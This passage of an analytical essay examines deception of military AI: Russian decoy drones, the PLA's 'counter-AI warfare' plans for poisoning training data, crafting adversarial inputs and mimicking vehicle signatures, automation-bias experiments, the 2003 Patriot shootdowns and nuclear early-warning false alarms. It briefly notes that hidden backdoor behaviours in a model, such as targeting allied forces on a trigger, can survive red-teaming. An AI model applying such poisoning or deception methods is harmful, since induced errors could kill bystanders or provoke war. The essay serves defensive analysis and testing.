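The share has since been lower. Anokhin's monthly figures, based on official Ukrainian counts, show 21,519 launches from September to December 2025, of which nearly 8,800, or about 41 per cent, were decoys. In April 2026 the share was 34 per cent, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. In *Over 8,000 drones a month*, from mid-2026, Frontliner puts the share at 35 to 40 per cent in large attacks and expects it to rise, because Russia planned to build about 50,000 decoys and 60,000 attack drones during the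 year.

Single nights vary too much to show a trend. President Zelenskyy said that just over 400 of the 810 drones on one night in September 2025 were Shaheds (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy*). On 26 November 2026, 76 of 113 drones were jet-powered Shaheds, so at most a third were decoys (Вакаренко, 2026, *Росія атакувала Україну ракетами та 113 дронами*). Anokhin partly explains the difference by noting that Russia uses proportionally more decoys in mass attacks, while attack drones can make up 80 per cent of a small raid. The counts are also approximate because decoys and Shaheds are hard to tell apart until they are shot down, especially at night, according to an expert in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds*.

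A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed-136 costs $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) compares the decoys with Western interceptor missiles, which cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars each. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $2,500 Gerbera spends 200 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, which removes most of the attacker's cost advantage, although the decoy still takes up a crew's time. Ukraine now builds its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to wear down Russian air defenses.

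A defender who could recognize a decoy might still not want to ignore it. Gerbera decoys can carry explosives, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, and some decoys have cameras that show Russia where the air defenses are.

The decoys' benefit to Russia is difficult to measure. On the night of 5 December 2025, when more than half of 653 drones were decoys, about 20 per cent of the attack drones hit something. The figure was 29 per cent for December as a whole, and 70 to 80 per cent on some days with only 100 to 200 drones. So the attack drones often did worst when they flew with the most decoys. But the mass attacks often went deeper into Ukraine, and the drones' hit rate doesn't measure what Anokhin thinks was the attacks' main purpose, which was to exhaust the air defenses so that expensive missiles could get through.

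There is much less evidence for Iran. Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) describes footage of American strikes on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an interest in portraying the strikes as wasted, and it gives no figures for how many hit decoys or what the decoys cost. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) calls wreckage from the region the clearest evidence yet that American forces use the ADM-160 there, and connects the decoy with spying on Iran's air defenses. A radar crew that switches on to track a decoy it mistakes for a bomber reveals where its radar is and how it operates.

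### China's plans for deceiving military AI

The most direct account of decoys drawing AI-assisted fire comes from an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert. Defense One reports that the Red Force set out decoy guns and what its commander called "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of units and troops. When the Blue Force attacked Red's artillery at night, its sensors and AI-assisted targeting led it to fire at the decoys and stand-ins, and it appeared to destroy Red's guns battery by battery. The firing gave away Blue's own positions, and Blue had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the exercise controllers stopped the action.

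Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that makes an enemy less certain from deception that makes him confident of something false. Russia's decoy drones mainly do the first, and the dummy guns at Zhurihe did the second. However, the exercise is limited evidence about AI. The story came from the Chinese military, which wanted to show off a clever commander, and Defense One does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the officers who used it. Good dummies might also have fooled officers with binoculars. The mistake harmed only Blue, because the dummies stood on an empty range.

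China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a broader concept that it calls "counter-AI warfare". According to Defense One, the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, ran an article that divided an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power and argued for attacking all three at once.

Attacks on data include feeding systems junk, adding corrupted examples to training sets, and changing how vehicles appear to sensors. The PLA proposes disguising vehicles with coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and visual profile and its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs, such as the adversarial patterns that researchers compute for image recognition. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centers to flooding the area with electromagnetic noise that overloads the enemy's computers.

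Strikes on data centers and floods of noise would mostly leave a system slow or blind. Imitating another vehicle or corrupting training data is more likely to cause an unintended engagement, because either can make the system identify the wrong object with high confidence. The PLA says it wants enemy AI to pursue false targets and miss real threats, which would protect Chinese forces. Defense One reports no plan to turn an enemy's weapons on third parties, but a force that learned to give a truck the profile of a launcher would have the means to do so.

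American doctrine has traditionally treated deceiving sensors as a way to influence the enemy commander's decisions. Ryan and Singer expect future deception to target algorithms as well, and they quote a 2022 Marine Corps publication that already describes deceiving the mind, the machine it relies on, "or both". In October 2026, Trevithick's *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* reported that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations.

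Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, goes further and wants forces of every size to aim their deception at the enemy's automated classification. His own evidence is about deceiving people. He once made a fake radio call from the command post, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken, and two minutes later Russian soldiers came out to check it. He writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and would benefit if armies believed that decoys fool AI, so this admission is more credible than his proposal. He also thinks a copied signature may work only until the other side has trained its system on confirmed examples.

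### How many alerts are real

Whether a decoy endangers anyone other than the shooter depends on what else is in the area. Suppose there are 20 real launchers, 80 decoys and 10,000 civilian vehicles, and the deployer's system flags 90 per cent of the launchers, half of the decoys and 0.1 per cent of the civilian vehicles. If deception then raises the rate for civilian vehicles to 1 per cent, the system flags 100 of them instead of 10.

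| Object | Number | Alerts at a civilian rate of 0.1% | Alerts at a civilian rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real launchers | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Decoys | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Civilian vehicles | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **68** | **158** |
| **Share of alerts that are real** | | **26%** | **11%** |

At first, decoys are the main problem, causing 40 of the 68 alerts. Without them, 18 of 28 alerts would be real. After the change, civilian vehicles cause 100 of the 158 alerts. The system still ignores 99 per cent of civilian vehicles, but there are 500 times as many of them as launchers. Even if only 0.58 per cent of civilian vehicles triggered an alert, they would make up half of all alerts.

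Suppose the deployer has 30 missiles, fires them at alerts chosen at random, and hits whatever it aims at. With no decoys and a civilian rate of 0.1 per cent, it would fire at all 28 alerts and hit 18 launchers and 10 civilian vehicles. With the decoys, it would hit about 8 launchers, 18 decoys and 4 civilian vehicles on average. The decoys would protect civilians as well as launchers, because they would use up missiles. If the civilian rate then rose to 1 per cent, the same 30 missiles would hit about 3 launchers, 8 decoys and 19 civilian vehicles.

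The protection depends on where the decoys stand. A missile that hits a plywood launcher in an empty field is merely wasted. If 20 of the 80 decoys stood in residential streets, about 10 of the alerts would direct fire into those streets, but the numbers in the table would stay the same. A deployer who tracks only how many alerts are real would miss this danger, and a deceiver thinking only of its launchers might miss it too. Ryan and Singer reprint maxims from a CIA research project, including a warning to planners that deception can have subtle and unwanted side effects.

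The rate at which the system flags civilian vehicles could rise even if no one altered a civilian vehicle. An army might hide its launchers by disguising them as refrigerated trucks, much as the PLA proposes to copy another vehicle's profile. At first the system would miss them. Once the deployer found out, it would probably retrain the system to catch the disguised launchers. Real refrigerated trucks would then score higher too, putting their drivers at greater risk. If 1,000 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles were such trucks and the retrained system flagged 9 per cent of them, the overall civilian rate would be about 1 per cent.

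Marking civilian vehicles directly looks much less practical. In the mock-shop experiment, printed patches made a known model misidentify a snack as an object the attacker had chosen 10 per cent of the time. If patches worked as often on vehicles, the deceiver would have to mark about 900 vehicles to add 90 false alerts.

Ukraine's air defenders, by contrast, can't safely ignore any alert. Roughly 60 per cent of incoming drones are armed, and a Shahed usually carries 50 kilograms of explosives, so the sensible rule is to engage every point on the radar. Under that rule, a decoy uses up an interceptor, and the falling debris may endanger people below. The rule is tolerable partly because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so almost anything unidentified in the sky is hostile. If a country with open airspace adopted the same rule during a similar attack, its air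 defenses could shoot down an airliner.

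## Whether a human operator or a second sensor catches the error

A person who can reject the machine's mistakes is an obvious safeguard against induced errors. Experiments so far suggest that people usually reject a mistake when they can see the evidence for themselves, but often accept it when they have nothing to check it against. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further than these findings and argues that oversight by a person who can only step in and stop the system "collapses under realistic operational conditions".

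### What the reviewer sees

Anyone who looked at the MIT team's 3D-printed turtle could tell it wasn't a rifle. A bus with an adversarial pattern on its roof also still looks like a bus to a person, so a reviewer with a sharp image could reject the label "launcher". But the reviewer may get only a label, a map symbol, or a radar track. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders in Israel left out how the army had derived its intelligence, so the leaders could not judge how much weight to give it.

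Some evidence of an error may disappear before anyone reviews it. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes systems that filter out competing hypotheses and present a single "best" target. If a classifier gives an object 0.55 for "launcher" and 0.50 for "bus", the commander never sees the second score, which is a strong hint that something is wrong.

An image doesn't help against every deception. People can also mistake a good dummy launcher for a real one, and they can't tell from a picture of a real launcher that its coordinates are false.

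### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the broadest test, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person had ten aircraft to identify, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People did so 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI changed about 20 per cent of their answers, those with a moderate background 25 per cent and those who knew most 16 per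 cent. Some of the changes corrected mistakes, so these figures are not error rates.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8 per cent of rounds and the public in 18 per cent. (As a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.)

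Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of all those rounds, which the researchers treat as algorithm aversion. That probably overstates the distrust, because the number of these cases is about as large as the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Tests done before a deception reveal little about how the system performs during one, though relying on them is sensible if the only danger is spontaneous error. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate. An opponent who saves a deception for one important moment would therefore face a crew with good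 reason to trust its system.

People did far worse when they couldn't check the advice. In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The participants didn't know that the advice was random and were unsure of their own memories, so deferring to the robot was not obviously foolish. Their position resembles that of a reviewer who has only a label, though the researchers did not intend the task to copy real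 targeting.

At the other extreme, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 Australian trainee officers who could watch the scene directly. They controlled a simulated gun and decided whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none, and the labels made no statistically significant difference. However, the researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, and an experiment this small could have missed a moderate effect. Even without AI labels, the trainees were not especially reliable. In one set of clips, they made many more wrong decisions when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably help.

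The study that most closely imitates real targeting is *Black Box Warfare*, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an actual decision-support system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many bystanders. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. More detailed information closed the gap. Against an induced error, however, extra detail helps only if some of it comes from a source that the deceiver has not influenced, because a dummy vehicle with a warm engine also supplies convincing detail.

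These experiments were brief, and none included an opponent who adapted to the participants. Habit may make people less careful. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, fires in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Nobody had tried to deceive the batteries, but their crews had to judge a false report from a display that gave them little information to check it against.

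The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. As it began its descent, the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the system's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, received no reply, and fired.

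The inquiry concluded that the transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. It also criticized the Patriot's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that might have shown the aircraft was friendly. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

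Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before the automatic mode could fire. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this precaution failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the battalion-level officer in charge gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

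An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who in its view had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, thought the board was judging with hindsight. He blamed the Army for trusting the system naively and preparing its operators badly. He had warned against the automatic mode in 1992, which gave him some reason to favor this explanation, but the British inquiry found similar faults in the training. American commanders later barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*.

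Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. An enemy who could create a false missile track or silence a friendly transponder would present a crew with much the same display as the crews saw in those two cases.

### Review time and tempo

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but that is not how long anyone had to review each one, because many people can review targets in parallel and planners can prepare some targets before a war begins.

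The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers. Giving each of 1,000 targets 30 minutes of one person's attention would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts. But armed forces adopt this software partly to need fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used the Maven targeting system and 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes. With 2,000 people, each could get 24 hours of work.

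The head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds. If the software saves time on gathering information, reviewers could in principle spend that time on checking, but commanders may prefer to use it to strike more targets. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day.

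Accounts differ on how much this has already shortened reviews. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a commenter on Schneier on Security, mentions reports that many Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

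People seem to rely more on AI when they are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which time pressure increased pathologists' reliance on AI and appeared to worsen their automation bias, although they generally resisted suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. More time helps a reviewer only if they can use it, for example to request a new image or ask a nearby unit what it can see. It also gives a short-lived false track a chance to disappear.

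### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor can expose a deception that works on only one kind of measurement. A printed pattern that changes a camera model's output barely changes a vehicle's radar echo. A lens reflector makes a small foam drone look large on radar, but an infrared camera close enough to resolve it would show its true size. The Forge, an Australian defense publication, recommends independent sensors of different types, so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system. It also warns that corrupted data can damage the combined result.

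Two sensors give less protection if they share a weakness. Two cameras on different drones may feed models trained on the same images, so one pattern could fool both. A camera and a radar may rely on the same false satellite position to place a target on the map. A deceiver can also copy several signatures at once, as the PLA proposes.

A second sensor's check can also lose its independence when the first sensor directs it. Suppose a radar reports a launcher and points a camera at the spot. If the software then accepts any vehicle-sized object there as confirmation, the camera has confirmed only that an object of that size is present. To test the radar's conclusion, the camera's software would have to classify the object without using the radar's identification.

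The Tornado case involved this kind of false confirmation. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because it received no transponder reply. When the Patriot's crew queried the aircraft and also got no reply, the silence looked like further evidence, but it came from the same broken transponder.

The rule for combining sensors also affects which deception is easier. If the system reports a target only when both sensors agree, a deceiver must fool both to cause a wrong shot but only one to hide a launcher. If either sensor is enough, the reverse is true. As with thresholds, a deployer could require both sensors to agree in a busy town and accept either one on a ship under missile attack.

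### Testing and training against a deceiver

A fixed set of test images can't reproduce an opponent who sees what works and changes his methods. The Forge argues that armed forces should include attacks on AI in their war games. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose simulated ranges and evaluations under time pressure, mainly to reveal AI systems that depart from their operators' intent. The same ranges could also host a team of deceivers.

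A useful test would set that team against the software and its operators together, and let the team try again after each result. The range should include buses, friendly vehicles and airliners as well as enemy targets, which the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe apparently did not. Testers could then count how many wrong recommendations led to a shot, not just how many the model made. Even this might not reveal a poisoned model, because Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that hidden behaviors, such as targeting allied forces when a trigger appears, can survive standard safety measures, including deliberate attacks by testers.

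Operators also need practice at overruling the machine. After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defense asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Instructors could insert false tracks into routine shifts, then show crews which clues they missed. A general warning that the machine may be wrong is a poor substitute. Dobos and colleagues suspect that their warning led some trainees to ignore all the labels, even correct ones.

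A deceiver can also exploit distrust. In the earlier example of a system that produced 100 false reports for every nine correct ones, an operator who dismissed every report would be right 92 per cent of the time but would miss every launcher. An enemy could send harmless decoys until a crew stopped responding, and then send missiles.

Operators who distrust the machine can also kill people it has identified correctly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgment instead.

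One possible rule is to hold fire whenever either the operator or the machine classifies the target as harmless. On Kahn and colleagues' account, that would have spared the airliner, and it would stop many strikes on mislabelled buses. It would not have saved the Tornado, which both the system and the crew misidentified as a missile. It would also let an enemy reliably protect a launcher with a disguise that fooled either the operator or the machine.

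## Deception of nuclear early-warning systems

A nuclear early-warning system uses satellites, radars and software to detect an incoming missile or air attack, but it doesn't fire anything itself. If someone deceived it into reporting an attack, the harm would come from leaders who believed the report and retaliated against a country that had not attacked. Like the commander who orders a strike on a bus marked as a launcher, they would hit their intended target but be wrong about what it was. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch.

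### How a missile warning reaches a president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described how the American system worked at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and computers compared it with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet launches. If the missile was real, ground radars should then have picked up a solid object, within minutes of launch for a submarine missile and several minutes later for an intercontinental one. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine may take much less. The senators called combining heat and radar detection an important cross-check because the two sensors measure different physical effects.

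Officers at four command posts compare what they see. One post belongs to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs the warning system. If the data are ambiguous, the duty officers hold a "missile display conference", which ends when NORAD's commander decides whether there is a threat. If there might be one, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, join a "threat assessment conference", whose members can order steps to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would include the president, but none had taken place when the senators wrote.

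Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look like a rocket motor to a satellite. Making the satellites less sensitive would risk missing a launch, so officers have to sort through many false indications. They held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, roughly one every four days. Four events went on to a threat assessment conference. If officers had not dismissed a warning at that stage either, the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, as estimated by Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints the estimate from Robert Gates's memoirs.

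### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Officers at other command posts noticed the contradiction within a minute, and a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the software had somehow reached the live display. NORAD could not reproduce exactly how this happened. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

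In June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD changed some zeros to twos in routine messages, so other command posts received reports of missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers soon rejected the reports because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

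On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch, then more, until there were five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*) think that high clouds over a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked the satellite warnings, reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Radar had not confirmed the launches either, and he reported a false alarm. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same fields from a different angle, so that reflected sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

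Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees with the many people who credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), he says that Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch and that nobody would have fired on that information. By his account, Soviet leaders would have given a preliminary order first and launched only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

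No enemy caused any of these alarms, and people recognized all of them as false. A deliberate deception might lack the clues they relied on, because a deceiver would try to show a plausible number of missiles and send every command post the same data. Petrov's reasoning may also be less reliable today. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear use, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). If states plan for small nuclear strikes, an officer who sees five missiles has less reason to dismiss them as a false alarm.

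A false warning can also be dangerous without causing a launch. In November 1979, ten American fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in response to one, without the president aboard. Journalists later asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see such precautions on their own warning systems and respond in kind. One official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

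### What is public about machine learning in warning

Nuclear warning systems have used automation for decades, but most of it follows rules that engineers wrote. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) distinguishes these systems from neural networks, which it considers too immature for nuclear operations without human control, and predicts that cautious government bureaucracies will be slow to adopt them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin (2019) was more optimistic about warning. He expected machine learning to find connections in large sets of intelligence data and help identify an attack sooner, which could give leaders more time. He expected much less change in the systems that control the weapons, because engineers can't fully explain what a learned model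 does.

It remains unclear how far AI has been integrated into early-warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, describes AI as being integrated into nuclear systems without the necessary safeguards. Two months later, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still called American early-warning systems semi-automated and wrote that AI *could* improve how they process, verify and present information. Neither source establishes that any country's missile warnings already depend on a learned model.

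### How AI could add a new way to be deceived

The RAND Corporation held three workshops with AI researchers and nuclear experts in 2017. The resulting paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), describes a group of participants it calls "Subversionists", who thought the main danger was that an enemy could trick the AI. This could matter even if the AI were not connected to a launcher. Leaders might come to trust an AI adviser that had beaten people in war games, and an enemy could then influence the leaders by influencing the adviser.

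Besides hacking, Geist and Lohn discuss data poisoning and manipulating a trained model's inputs. An enemy might poison the data without access to the deployer's computers by setting a false precedent with its own behavior. For instance, it could repeat a troop movement until a model learned to treat it as routine. An enemy trying to mislead a trained model that assesses the risk of war might have to move forces in a particular pattern or issue statements in a particular order. Geist and Lohn think this would be harder than fooling an image classifier, because the attacker may not know all the inputs, but still possible in principle.

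The paper's example is a false negative, in which an enemy might believe it had found a pattern of launches that the AI would judge safe even with missiles in flight, and could be tempted to strike first. The paper does not work through the opposite case, in which a deceiver makes the AI report an attack that isn't happening. The same weakness would allow this in theory, but a country that deceived its rival's system in this way would be inviting a nuclear strike on itself. The deceiver would more likely be someone else, or a country that only wanted to make its rival ignore later warnings.

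In another chapter of Boulanin's volume, Avin and Amadae argue that the systems around the nuclear core are the most exposed. Designers protect the core well and hesitate to put machine learning there, but are more likely to use it in satellites that relay images, simulators that test strategies, or networks that bring news to officials. Many of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker might interfere with one for a conventional purpose, and the victim might mistake the interference for an attack on its nuclear forces. Avin and Amadae admit that it is hard to describe a full chain of events from a compromised outer system to an unauthorized launch.

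### What a deceiver would have to imitate

Faking a missile attack is much harder than faking a truck-mounted launcher. The deceiver would need heat sources that resembled rocket motors in plausible launch locations. Radars far apart would then have to detect objects at times and positions that matched the launches. A device that injects false echoes into one radar can't easily produce matching detections on the others.

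A real rocket would be more convincing. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise. The projected impact area of one looked unusual enough that the Americans held a threat assessment conference. But few third parties have such missiles, and the satellites would also show the launch site.

In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the false data entered the warning system's computers downstream of the sensors. This suggests an easier place to interfere, since someone who broke into those computers would not have to imitate heat or radar echoes. Officers caught the errors because some command posts also received data directly from the satellites and radars. That protection would be weaker if a single model combined all the sensor data into one assessment and officers stopped looking at the separate feeds. The risk would be much smaller if the model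 only helped filter the data from one satellite. The danger AI adds therefore depends largely on where in the warning system a country uses it.

The shortage of training data could reduce or increase the risk. Armed forces have recorded many test launches, so a model can learn what a launch looks like, but nobody has recorded a nuclear exchange. A country that considers this too little data may keep learned models out of the assessment, which leaves a deceiver no such model to exploit. If the country instead trains a model on simulations, as Geist and Lohn suggest it might, the model will learn how the country's planners imagine an attack, and an enemy who stole the simulations would know what to imitate. Geist and Lohn add that people have no experience of nuclear war to learn from either.

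They also think AI could make early warning more reliable, and cite the 1983 false alarm as the kind of error it might prevent. This is plausible for false alarms with natural causes, such as reflected sunlight, because these causes recur and engineers can record them. It is less plausible for false alarms caused by a deceiver who keeps looking for inputs the model was not trained on.

### What a second alarm is worth

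Cross-checking protects against accidents much better than against a deception that fools both sensors, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. Each of two sensors detects 99 per cent of attacks, and each gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If one sensor reports an attack, and nobody has looked at the other, the chance that the attack is real is:

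> P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

The table gives the same calculation as numbers of days, out of a million.

| What officers see | Days with a real attack | Days without one | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Alarms from both, with independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Alarms from both, if a deception fools both on 1 day in 10,000 | 98 | 101 | 49% |

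Independent errors almost never coincide, so a second alarm raises the chance from 9 to 99 per cent. But a deception that fools both sensors on 100 of the million days brings it back to about half. Better sensors would hardly help. Once their own errors are rare, the result depends mainly on how likely an attack is compared with a deception:

> P(attack | two alarms) ≈ a / (a + d)

Here a is the daily chance of an attack and d is the daily chance of a deception that fools both sensors. A third sensor would help a great deal if the deception did not affect it. If it had the same error rates as the others and also reported an attack, the chance that the attack was real would rise to 99.9 per cent.

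These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true value of d. A daily attack chance of 1 in 10,000 means one attack every 27 years on average, which is probably too high for peacetime. At 1 in a million, even two independent alarms would mean only a 49 per cent chance of a real attack.

In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. A single alarm would then raise that chance to 91 per cent. If they still assumed that deceptions happen on 1 day in 10,000, two alarms would make them 99 per cent sure. But a deceiver could wait for a crisis like this. If the chance of a deception that day was also 1 in 100, the correct figure after two alarms would again be about 50 per cent.

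### War provoked by a third party

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst that sets off a reaction. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that AI has made such a war more plausible, because a group no longer needs its own nuclear weapon to cause one.

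Johnson gives three scenarios in a shorter version, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. In the first, a non-state group attacks the computers of two nuclear rivals and makes each believe that the other did it. One of them strikes to pre-empt the attack it expects. In the second, during a period of tension, someone floods social media with false satellite images and location data that show one country's mobile nuclear launchers on the move. Its rival can't verify the images in time and attacks. The third involves a deepfake video of generals planning a surprise attack. Hackers working for another state get it into the intelligence system of the country the generals seem to be threatening, where AI helps collect and analyze the material.

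These scenarios mostly involve disinformation, with little deception of sensors. Johnson thinks a third party might launch cyberattacks on early-warning satellites and radars, but he considers this beyond less sophisticated groups for now and expects AI to make such attacks easier. The harder step in his scenarios comes after the deception, when a government would have to start a war based on a video or some images, without asking its rival or checking its own satellites. He acknowledges that a government could expose the forgery or that the two sides could resolve the matter privately.

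His main real example is from 2016, when a website published a false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defense ministry then said the report was false. The minister had believed a crude fake, but he only posted a message. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and neither one's sensors had raised an alarm. A forged video that appeared within minutes of a false radar track would be more dangerous than either alone, because officers might treat the two as independent evidence.

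### Pledges of human control

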